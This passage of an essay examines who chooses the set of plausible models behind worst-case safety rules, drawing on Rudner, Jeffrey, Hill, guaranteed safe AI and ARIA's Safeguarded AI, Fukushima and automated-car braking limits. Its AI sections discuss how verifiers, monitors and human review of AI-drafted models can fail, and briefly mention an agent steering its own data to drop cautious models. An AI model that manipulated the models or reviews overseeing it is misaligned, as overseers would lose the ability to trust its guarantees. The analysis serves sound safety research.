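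Given 79 years of annual returns with a standard deviation of 19 per cent, two models of the average return have a detection error probability of 0.1 if their averages are about 5.5 percentage points apart, and 0.2 if they are about 3.6 points apart. An investor who guards against every model with an error probability of at least 0.1 therefore considers a wider set of models than one who sets the threshold at 0.2. Four times as much data would halve both gaps.

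Whoever chooses the error probability determines how wide the set is. Hansen and Sargent claim only that the method helps limit the set to "empirically plausible" amounts of robustness. The method does not account for the harm that a model predicts. A fall of 5 points in average returns could ruin a pensioner who lives on them but would hardly matter to someone investing spare cash, even though both would find it equally hard to distinguish the model with the fall from the one without it.

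Whoever writes the approximating model also has more influence than the method suggests. Suppose that model treats a certain disaster as impossible, while an alternative gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and is otherwise identical. Under the alternative, the probability of 79 years without the disaster is 92 per cent, and the detection error probability over that period is 0.46, close to the 0.5 of a pure guess. But relative entropy is infinite when the alternative allows an event that the approximating model rules out. Any finite limit on relative entropy therefore excludes the alternative, however weak the evidence against it.

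### Higher stakes and larger sets

In *Confidence and Decision*, Brian Hill (2013) proposes that the size of the set should depend on what is at stake. His decision maker has a family of nested sets, in which larger sets express vaguer opinions held with more confidence. The stakes of each decision determine which set to use, and the decision maker takes the worst case over that set.

Suppose hydrologists have moderate confidence that the chance of a cellar flooding this year is between 2 and 4 per cent, and high confidence that it is between 1 and 10 per cent. A household has furniture worth 100 in its cellar and can move it for 5. A hospital has a generator in its cellar that would cost 1,000,000 to lose and 50,000 to move.

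| Decision | Stakes | Range used | Worst expected loss | Cost of moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | Low | 2 to 4 per cent | 4 | 5 | leave it |
| Generator | High | 1 to 10 per cent | 100,000 | 50,000 | move it |

All the hospital's costs are 10,000 times the household's. If both used the same set and cared only about expected cost, they would make the same choice. A defender of expected utility could object that Hill counts the stakes twice, since a serious loss already has a low utility. Hill would answer that utilities measure how bad an outcome is, whereas the stakes determine how much confidence someone needs in a probability before relying on it.

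This separates the beliefs and caution that Anna's bets mixed together. The nested sets represent beliefs, which an expert can defend or criticise using evidence. The decision maker has to supply the caution by choosing which set to use at each level of stakes.

The decision maker also has to say what counts as one decision. If 10,000 households each leave their furniture in the cellar, their combined costs equal the hospital's. Each household may choose to leave it there, but a council deciding for all of them would move it. Similarly, a bank may treat each message as a minor decision, but sending the same sentence to thousands of customers can be a major one.

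Estimating the stakes is also difficult, because the models that predict the worst outcomes may be only in the larger set. In the bank example, models A and B predict that at most 2 per cent of readers will misunderstand the message about the fee, and only C predicts that nearly everyone will. Someone who used the small set to judge the stakes could decide that they were minor and conclude that the small set was enough. The decision maker therefore has to estimate the stakes from the larger set, even if they end up using the smaller one for the decision.

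Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg (2021) adapt the approach to groups of scientific models in *Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles*. Their example is an insurer that uses hurricane models to set prices. The models give different forecasts of how often hurricanes will reach land, and a weighted average would hide the differences. With nested sets, the insurer can use a narrow range of forecasts when little is at stake and a wide one when a mistake would be serious.

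For example, suppose the best-supported models predict 0.5 to 0.7 landfalls a year and a wider group predicts 0.4 to 1.0. If each landfall leads to $100 million in claims, the highest expected claims are $70 million a year under the narrow range and $100 million under the wide one. An insurer with large reserves might base its prices on $70 million, but one that a bad season would bankrupt has reason to use $100 million.

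The scientists still have to decide which models belong in which group. If several models share an assumption, their agreement gives little reason for confidence, just as five neural networks with the same blind spot give little more protection than one.

### Rudner's argument from the cost of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a general reason to doubt that evidence alone could settle such questions. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argues that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is partly an ethical question. Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

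Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People rightly demand much stronger evidence for the drug hypothesis. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

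A worst-case rule involves the same kind of judgement each time it drops a model. If the model was true, dropping it can lead to harm. If it was false, keeping it can block a useful action. Suppose the posteriors are sound and only one cautious model is in dispute. Dropping that model at a posterior of *p* has the lower expected cost only if:

> *p* × cost of ignoring a real danger < (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

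A cutoff of 0.05 therefore amounts to treating an ignored danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a cutoff of 0.001 amounts to treating it as 999 times as bad. Observing how customers read letters cannot show which ratio is right.

The mathematical guarantees do not avoid this, because someone still has to choose δ, the chance of failure that is acceptable.

Isaac Levi (1960) defended a more limited role for values in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?*, arguing that anyone committed to scientific standards of inference may not use their own moral views to decide how much evidence to require. That is a good reason not to change the significance level to suit a favourite policy. But a shared standard still balances one kind of error against another. The 5 per cent level may be reasonable for publishing a finding about stock returns but far too lax for deciding that a drug is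 safe.

### Jeffrey's reply and the yes-or-no set

Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave decisions to the people who must act. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and an error may do more harm in some than in others. For example, if a batch of polio vaccine could go to children or to animals, no single level of evidence is right for accepting that it contains no active virus. A scientist who reports a probability lets each user apply a suitable standard.

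Rudner had anticipated this and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98. Jeffrey responded that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about that degree. He is right, because someone can be 98 per cent confident that it will rain without first accepting that the probability of rain is 98 per cent.

His reply works less well when a rule needs a set of models. The bank's statisticians could report posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 without saying which models are plausible, but the guardrail can't apply a worst-case rule until someone decides which models to include. Jeffrey could accept this, since whoever chooses the models is making a decision and is supposed to use values. But the boundary still depends on the consequences of error, even though the statisticians left them out of their report.

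Jeffrey could also say that nobody should draw the line, because a decision maker with probabilities and utilities can maximise expected utility. The average risk from the bank's message is 0.0286, so the bank should send it if deceiving a customer is less than about 35 times as bad as the answer is useful. But people turned to worst-case rules because they were unsure the posterior was sound, and averaging uses the same posterior.

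A more basic problem is that scientists make yes-or-no choices before they have any probabilities to report. They choose which models to write down, which data to use, how to classify unclear observations and which prior to start from. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, discusses studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous liver slides showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than dismissing them does, so a scientist who then reports only a probability has already taken a position on those slides.

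A follower of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to give each slide a probability too. That would help with the slides, and scientists should do it where they can. But the process has to stop somewhere, because no one can report a probability for a model that nobody has thought of.

Jeffrey's advice is therefore sound as a way of presenting results. When scientists report the whole ranking of models instead of only a plausible set, they leave the choice of cutoff to the people who use the results. Even so, evidence alone does not fix the boundary, because values can affect both the cutoff and the work that produced the ranking.

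### Dividing the work between experts and those who bear the risk

For a proposed action, experts can show the people at risk where along the ranking of models the verdict changes and which model changes it. This is more useful to them than a finished set or a bare list of posteriors. The bank's experts could report that every model with a posterior above 0.02 puts the risk at 2 per cent or less, and that the next one, with a 2 per cent chance of being true, predicts that nine in ten readers will be deceived. A customer can form a view about that without understanding Bayes' rule, but could say almost nothing useful about whether α should be 0.05 or 0.016.

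The decision maker in these theories usually bears the consequences, but the bank mostly doesn't. A blocked message takes up some staff time, while a misleading one costs the customer money. If the bank chooses the cutoff alone, it has a reason to give false alarms too much weight, even if its experts rank the models perfectly. Rudner's argument applies to the harm an error does to everyone it affects, so customers or someone acting for them should have a say in how the bank balances the two kinds of error.

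People also need to know about the choices the experts made before the ranking existed. The experts could repeat the analysis with several reasonable priors and different treatments of doubtful data. If the verdict on the message never changes, disagreement about those choices doesn't matter for this decision. Otherwise, people should see the result of each analysis.

Even with all this information, the people at risk may want different cutoffs. A customer with a large balance loses nothing if the sentence about the fee is misleading and would rather have quick answers, while one with little money may prefer the bank to stay silent. The theories of Hill and of Gärdenfors and Sahlin describe a decision maker with a single attitude to risk, so they do not settle whose attitude should count when one rule applies to everybody.

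## Proposals for AI in which people write the models

Even with an agreed cutoff, the question of who should write the models remains open. Some AI safety researchers propose that humans should write them, or at least approve each one before an AI system relies on it. One detailed version of this proposal is called guaranteed safe AI, and a UK government agency has funded an attempt to build it since 2024.

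### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name for any AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. It can be one model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for instance that the chance of a collision stays below one in a million per journey.
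- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification under the world model and produces evidence, such as a formal proof, that other people can check.

When the world model is a set, a specification that limits the chance of a violation is a worst-case rule. The verifier takes the set as an input, so the proof cannot show whether the set is a good one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore separately require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than could really happen. People have to judge whether a model meets this requirement.

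The verifier is easier to trust, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof even when finding it is very hard. A powerful AI that nobody trusts can therefore search for the proof. Mistakes are then most likely to go unnoticed in the world model and the specification.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to obtain a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table adds who would control the plausible set under each approach.

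| Level | World model | Who controls the plausible set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | Whoever picks the data and trains the system |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Its developers, through the data and the design |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models | The training process and the prior, with some checks by people |
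| 3 | Causal models, perhaps drafted by machine, that experts audit in full | The experts, if they can add models as well as reject them |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | Physicists, and whoever describes the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody, because the set contains everything |

The Bayesian guardrails of Bengio and colleagues belong at Level 2. People can test such a system by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. A system could pass this test and still never generate a model of a danger that no publication describes.

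At Level 3, experts make the final decision on every model. Level 4 is more rigorous, but people must still supply facts about human cells to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because even perfect physics would not reveal this. Level 5 avoids paralysis only when the specification concerns the system itself. For example, a proof that a program always returns a sorted list holds in any world, but it does not show that the list is harmless to the person who reads it.

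Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write entirely by hand at Level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because no proof from physics supports a traffic engineer's model of drivers.

A designer can model the sensors rigorously and the people nearby more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do, without giving probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every item. A delivery robot's model might list stopping, turning and running as the things a pedestrian can do. Anyone can read such a list, but the verifier will not check for a pedestrian who falls over unless somebody adds falling to it.

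### Why let people write the models

An agent cannot remove a cautious model from a set that people have written and fixed. The agent no longer proposes the hypotheses, and its data affect the set only if the experts revise their models in response.

People can also inspect a written model, which may be much easier than inspecting the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess with a program that plays chess well. The rules fit on a page, while the program may be too complex for anyone to follow. But they concede that it might be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both readable and highly accurate.

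Their political argument is that if a developer has to state every assumption, regulators and the public can challenge specific ones. Parties who distrust one another can also check the same proof. They point out that several nuclear treaties were possible largely because each side could verify what the other was doing.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research in the UK, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director, Dalrymple (2024), set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*.

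The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that decides whether an AI system may be used. AI assistants would talk to scientists, read papers and data, and propose changes to a shared mathematical model. Experts in the field would supervise them, and teams of people would audit the model and review every change. A more powerful AI would then design a controller, such as one for an electricity grid, and write a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a limit under every plausible starting condition. A simple, trusted program would check the proof.

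In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for machine-learning teams, experts write the models and AI assists them. It asks for models that people can audit and that agree with the leading scientific understanding. This helps exclude models from cranks, but it could also exclude a correct warning that most scientists do not yet accept.

Under the plan, groups of other stakeholders would discuss which risks were acceptable and decide whether each system should go into use. They would therefore have more influence over the prohibition and the limit than over the models.

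To handle disagreement about the facts, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for mathematicians, requires the chance of harm to stay within the limit "for all models in the class". It suggests *credal sets* as a starting point. A credal set contains several probability distributions and every mixture of them. If one engineer puts the yearly chance of a pump failure at 1 per cent and another at 4 per cent, the set contains both figures and everything between. The verifier uses whichever figure is worst for the plan, so nobody has to average the estimates or choose between the engineers.

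ARIA also wanted a version-control system, like the ones programmers use to track changes. Participants at an early workshop asked how such a system could represent conflicting versions.

These tools can record a disagreement, but somebody still has to decide whose estimates belong in the set. Dalrymple reduced this problem by planning early applications in fields with a solid scientific consensus, where small initial differences do not greatly change the prediction. His candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

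### The programme in late 2026

ARIA has since stopped selecting a team for its £18 million machine-learning award and moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple says that he would probably have selected no team. He expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, makes cybersecurity the initial focus in the second version of the plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She writes that early international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA is now backing eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware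 are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The eight new projects give the people who write the models an easier task than the original plan did. A program's code is available in full, so people mainly have to describe what the program should do, what it will run on and what an attacker could do. In an earlier project closer to the original plan, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the new projects do not test whether experts can write an adequate model of a hospital or a city.

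### A dose that three models allow

A medical example with invented figures shows what a verifier can and cannot establish. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system set the dose of a drug that patients receive through a drip. The prohibition is that the drug's concentration in the blood must not exceed 20 milligrams per litre, and the limit is a 1 per cent chance of this for each patient. After several days the concentration settles at:

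> concentration = dose per hour / clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. At a dose of 30 milligrams an hour, the concentration ends up above 20 milligrams per litre if clearance is below 1.5 litres an hour.

Three experts each write a model of how clearance varies between patients. All three assume a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 litres an hour.

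| Model | What slows clearance | Average clearance (litres an hour) | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | Weak kidneys | 3.0 | 0.14 per cent |
| Age | Old age | 2.8 | 0.47 per cent |
| Liver | Liver disease | 2.7 | 0.82 per cent |

The verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most 0.82 per cent under every model in the set. This is within the limit, so the system may give the dose.

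One antibiotic blocks the enzyme that breaks the drug down, and none of the experts has described it. Suppose it halves the clearance that the age model predicts for each patient who takes it. Their average clearance falls to 1.4 litres an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and each has a 66 per cent chance of exceeding the safe concentration. If one patient in 20 takes the antibiotic and the age model is right about the others, 3.7 per cent of all patients will exceed the safe concentration.

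The proof is correct, and it remains correct after the hospital learns about the antibiotic, because it is only about the three models. A second verifier would start from the same models and reach the same result. The models don't cover patients on the antibiotic, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Once somebody adds a fourth model that does, the verifier rejects the dose for these patients and allows them at most about 16 milligrams an hour.

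### Dangers that nobody imagined

A good pharmacist might catch the oversight about the antibiotic. Other dangers may be unknown to every expert, so realizability is doubtful for a list of three models.

In reply, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend deliberately loose models. For example, an expert could write a model in which clearance might be as low as 0.8 litres an hour for any reason. The highest safe dose would then be 0.8 × 20 = 16 milligrams an hour, which would protect most patients on the antibiotic even though the expert has never heard of that drug. But every patient would get about half the previous dose, which might be too little to treat them. The loose model also would not protect against a fault elsewhere, such as a pump that delivers twice the dose it reports.

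They also recommend monitoring. While the system runs, people or software check whether the observations fit the world model, and a trusted backup takes over if they do not. Suppose the drug spreads through 35 litres of body fluid. After a day on the drip, the concentration is about 9 milligrams per litre in an average patient under the age model and 13 in one who takes the antibiotic. Under each of the three models, a reading that high has less than a 1 per cent chance. The concentration takes nearly three days to reach 20, so a nurse who tests the blood on the first day can lower the dose in time.

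This is a strong reply for dangers that build up slowly and show up in something people measure. It does not help with a sudden, fatal allergic reaction. Somebody also has to set another cutoff for how unusual a reading must be before the backup takes over.

### Models of a whole society

A drip affects one patient at a time, but an AI system that advised a government could cause harm through markets, elections, rumours or laws. It may be impossible to write a model that covers all of these. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to this objection.

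The first reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a system provably meets its specification under the model, then the system meets the specification in the real world for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. The reply suits short tasks, and its proponents suggest limiting how long a system may run before it is verified again. But the bound requires knowing ε, which is hard to estimate when the model could be wrong because of a mechanism nobody has imagined.

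They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need them to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably. This does not show that people could write or understand such models. The AI would also need to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety model has to cover every way a plan could cause harm.

Finally, supporters of these proposals reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a written model at least makes those beliefs visible. This is correct, and it is a good reason to prefer a written model to a hidden one, but it is a weaker reason to trust a guarantee that depends on the written model.

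Their more modest point, that a world model does not have to be complete, is more convincing. Proving that a program never sends data outside one channel does not require a model of the economy. But with incomplete models, the approach suits narrow prohibitions best, because a ban on misleading people would require a model of what people believe.

Ammann suggests that in fields such as climate science and epidemiology, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Checking for consistency could expose contradictions between models, but models that agree with one another can all leave out the same mechanism.

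### Reviewers who approve what an AI drafted

Under Dalrymple's plan, AI assistants draft much of the model and people review every change. The review could become a formality. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 dangerous mistakes. If careful reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, 2 remain. If the AI drafts 20,000 changes with the same error rate, there are 400 mistakes, and hurried reviewers who catch only 60 per cent leave 160.

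As one safeguard, the plan would limit the drafting assistants to roughly human ability and keep the more powerful AI away from the model. Ammann argues that when AI systems produce proofs that a computer can check, people can concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. She wants researchers to develop tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools are research goals, so nobody yet knows how much they will help.

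These inspections, like any others, should catch mistakes in the draft more easily than omissions. Under the original plan, engineers would also have adapted the assistants and the controller from the same general-purpose AI model, so the assistants could omit the same dangers that the controller failed to account for.

The hospital could reduce this risk by asking its experts to list possible causes of harm before they see the draft. A pharmacist starting from a blank page might well write down the antibiotic, but might only correct the figures if given three well-written models to check.

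### Too many models to allow anything

If experts keep adding models, the rule may eventually forbid every action. This risk is limited partly because a new model changes the verdict on an action only if it rates that action as more dangerous than every other model does. A million models could predict different exact concentrations for each patient and still all predict that 5 milligrams an hour is safe.

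Dalrymple also describes the black-box simplex architecture, which always has a fallback. Before each action, a verifier checks that a simple backup controller would very probably still be able to bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once. The previous check has already established that the backup can recover from the current state.

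For a self-driving car, the backup might slow the car and stop it at the roadside. The design needs a backup that is safe under every model in the set, but one may not exist. For example, if one model predicts that a patient will die without a drug, and another predicts that any useful dose will be fatal, no backup passes the check. Someone then has to choose between the models, or a doctor has to decide about the patient without a guarantee.

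### More people who can add models

A larger group of authors might have included the antibiotic. HASH used interviews to gather information from a wider range of people, but a small team still wrote the models. Rival teams, public challenge and a right to add models would each give more people influence over the models.

Rival teams would write their models separately. If each of three teams has an independent 30 per cent chance of overlooking the antibiotic, the chance that all three overlook it is 2.7 per cent. But teams that learned from the same textbook may share its omissions, just as separately trained reward models shared some errors. A team of pharmacists, one of nurses and one of engineers would probably be more useful than three teams of pharmacists. The verifier should receive every team's models, because a committee that merged them into one might drop the only model with the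 warning.

Public challenge gives a say to people whom no one thought to invite. Dalrymple and colleagues describe other safety-critical industries in which developers must state the assumptions behind a safety claim and a regulator or the public can dispute them. A patient who had fallen ill on the antibiotic could object to the hospital's models. However, the burden is on the challenger, and the hospital can keep using the old set of models while it considers the complaint. People will also find it hard to dispute an assumption that the modellers never noticed they were making. Ammann lists contestability, or how people can dispute such systems once they are in use, among the programme's open questions.

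A right to add models would reverse the burden of proof, because a qualified person's model would enter the set at once and stay until somebody gave a good reason to remove it. A pharmacist who noticed the antibiotic could add a fourth model, and the guardrail would lower the affected patients' doses the same day.

This risks giving every contributor a veto. A rival drug company could add a model in which clearance is almost zero, and the guardrail would forbid any dose. The hospital could require new models to fit the existing records, but a model can fit every past record and still predict disaster tomorrow. It could also require contributors to name a mechanism and the patients it affects, so that one warning does not change every patient's treatment. Each addition could expire after a few weeks unless a panel renewed it.

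Rival teams suit the period before a system goes into use, when a delay does less harm, and a right to add models suits the period afterwards. With that right, the panel would decide which warnings stay in place, so it should include both people who could be poisoned by too high a dose and people who need the drug.

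## How worst cases were chosen for nuclear plants, automated cars and frontier AI

Nuclear operators, carmakers and AI companies already use safety rules that must hold in every scenario somebody has judged plausible. For three such rules, the record shows who made that judgement, what test they used and what happened afterwards. People in organisations narrowed these sets of scenarios, so we can learn little from them about a learning agent that steers its own data or hypotheses. Three hand-picked cases, one of them well known because it ended in disaster, also cannot show how often such sets fail.

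### The tsunami in Fukushima Daiichi's design

The design basis of a nuclear plant is the set of events it must withstand without a serious accident. For Fukushima Daiichi, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) first assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. In 2002 TEPCO recalculated the height with a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and got 5.7 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, so a 5.7-metre wave threatened only the equipment at the shore.

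The method is itself a worst-case rule. Engineers list the earthquakes that could send a tsunami to the site, starting from the historical record. They simulate each earthquake many times with different positions, depths and angles, and design for the highest simulated wave. This allows generously for errors about the earthquakes on the list, but not for earthquakes missing from it.

The historical record contained no great earthquake near the deep-sea trench off Fukushima. But in July 2002 a Japanese government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench. It put the chance for any particular stretch at about 6 per cent in 30 years, which implies about 8 per cent over 40 years of operation.

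In 2008, TEPCO's engineers took a model of the earthquake that had devastated the Sanriku coast in 1896, moved it south to the waters off Fukushima, and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. A separate calculation, using a model of an earthquake in 869, gave 8.7 to 9.2 metres.

Managers adopted neither figure. They asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further and kept the existing design basis in the meantime. According to TEPCO's timeline, its March 2008 interim report on earthquake safety had already left tsunamis for the final report. After the accident, a TEPCO official called the higher figures the product of "an extreme simulation", according to press reports reposted by japanreportplus (2011). The head of the regulator's earthquake-safety section said he first saw those figures on 7 March 2011.

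Four days later, a wave of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

The set of earthquakes lacked coverage. Adding the rejected 2008 model would have provided it, because that model's wave was at least as high as the real one, even though the model was wrong about the magnitude 9.0 earthquake itself. Adding only the model of the 869 earthquake would not have been enough, because its highest wave stayed below the level of the reactor buildings.

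It is less certain that acting on the estimate would have saved the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the design earthquake had been "grossly underestimated". But in 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for damages, reasoning that a seawall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the real flood, which was larger and came over the site from another direction. In 2025 the court also upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, because it did not think the evidence had made a wave above 10 metres a realistic enough prospect. The seawall ruling is a fair warning against designing in detail for one predicted flood. The protection from watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have depended much less on where the water came from.

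### Who controlled the tsunami standard

The official inquiries paid as much attention to how the standard was set as to its figures. NAIIC (2012), the independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, criticised the power companies' deep involvement in the opaque process that produced the 2002 method, which the regulator then used as a standard without examining it closely. The report's executive summary calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It traces the root causes to organisations and rules that "supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions", rather than to any individual's incompetence.

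The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found the same weakness in the regulator. Its 2011 mission to Japan concluded that the plant had too few layers of protection against tsunamis. It also found that the official 2006 guidance contained no concrete criteria for re-evaluating the hazard, and that TEPCO had made its 2002 re-evaluation voluntarily, without a review by the regulator. The agency's later report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, adds that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to its higher estimates and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly.

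TEPCO therefore helped write the standard, applied it to its own plant, and decided whether a new estimate was credible enough to count. It would also have had to pay for better defences. Its request for further study was not unreasonable, since scientists disagreed about the trench, but the serious mistake was to leave the lower figure in force during the study. If outsiders had had the right to add models, TEPCO would have had to use the 15.7-metre figure in the meantime.

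Further down the coast, an outside estimate helped protect the Tokai plant. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture published its own tsunami assessment, and the Japan Atomic Power Company responded by raising the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water came through an unfinished part of the wall and disabled one pump, but the remaining pumps were enough to cool the reactor.

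The Japan Society of Civil Engineers has since acknowledged its share of the failure, writing that its members must face the fact that they could not estimate the scale of the earthquake and tsunami. According to the society's appendix on the history of its method, the method had also become the basis for the tsunami chapter of the Japan Electric Association's guidelines by 2008. Both documents rested on the same list of earthquakes, so the second organisation's approval did not independently confirm the method.

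A test based on a long period would have made it harder for the managers to delay. According to the American Nuclear Society, US plants must withstand the most severe natural events known or estimated to have happened in the last 10,000 years. The Japanese government's estimate implied an earthquake off Fukushima about once in 500 years, so the managers would have struggled to leave such an earthquake out under that test, although someone would still have had to decide whether to believe the estimate.

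### How hard the car in front might brake

An automated car also has to allow for events its designers cannot predict individually. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that follows RSS must be able to avoid causing a collision whatever other road users do, as long as they stay within certain limits.

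The simplest rule sets the distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the limits allow. The automated car behind takes some time to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. It then brakes at a rate it can be sure of achieving. The required gap is the stopping distance of the rear car minus that of the front car:

> gap = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

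Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* the speed of the front car, ρ the reaction time, *a* the greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the braking rate of the rear car and *B* the greatest braking rate of the front car. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 15.25 metres before braking and 80.1 metres while braking, or 95.3 metres in total. The gap then depends on *B*.

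| Assumed greatest braking of the front car (m/s²) | Front car's stopping distance (m) | Required gap (m) | Gap in seconds of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.0 | 20.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 56.3 | 39.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 45.0 | 50.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit (the car stops dead) | 0 | 95.3 | 3.2 |

Raising the assumed maximum braking of the front car from 6 to 10 metres per second squared makes the required gap two and a half times as long. If the designers choose 6 and the front car brakes at 10, the rear car will hit it after about 2.4 seconds, while travelling about 49 kilometres an hour faster, even though the software followed its rule perfectly.

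The last row allows for a front car that runs into a stationary lorry. Designers could require that gap, but in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it, and the automated car would have to keep falling back. This is a mild form of paralysis, so somebody has to choose a lower value for *B*.

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted regulation to settle such values, but the industry standard that followed, IEEE 2846, does not contain them. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published it in 2022. Jack Weast of Intel, which then owned Mobileye, chaired the working group. For common situations such as following a car or approaching a pedestrian, the standard lists the aspects of other road users' behaviour that a safety model must assume limits for, including how hard a car brakes, how fast it moves sideways and how long its driver takes to react. The limits must cover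 "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, but the developer chooses the numbers unless a regulator has set them.

The working group thus decided which questions a developer must answer but did not set the answers. This still helps outsiders, because a regulator can ask a company for its value of *B* and compare it with measurements of real braking. But measurements can only show how often drivers brake harder than *B*. If one hard stop in 10,000 exceeds it, data cannot settle whether that is rare enough, which is consistent with Rudner's argument about inductive risk.

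The choice also affects who takes the blame. Under RSS, an automated car that kept the required gap and responded properly is not responsible for hitting a front car that braked harder than the assumed limit. A manufacturer that chooses *B* therefore has some influence over which of its future collisions count as its fault, while the people in the front car bear part of the risk.

No inquiry comparable to the Fukushima reports has examined a wrong value of *B*. The best-documented failure of an automated car's assumptions predates the standard and involved a system that did not use RSS. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification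 of her, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The board also blamed the safety driver's inattention and Uber's poor safety practices. Such pedestrians are about as foreseeable as any danger in traffic, but a limit on how fast they were assumed to walk could not have helped while the software left them out.

### Which threats an AI company tracks

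Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and describe what they will do if a system becomes capable of causing them. The frameworks have a weakness similar to that of a worst-case risk calculation, even though they do not include one, because a danger the company does not track cannot trigger the special safeguards.

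The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, appeared in December 2023 and included a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed these alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Two months later, the second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that list with three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability now had to create a risk that met five criteria:

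- It is plausible, which means that somebody can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so that tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is severe. OpenAI defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
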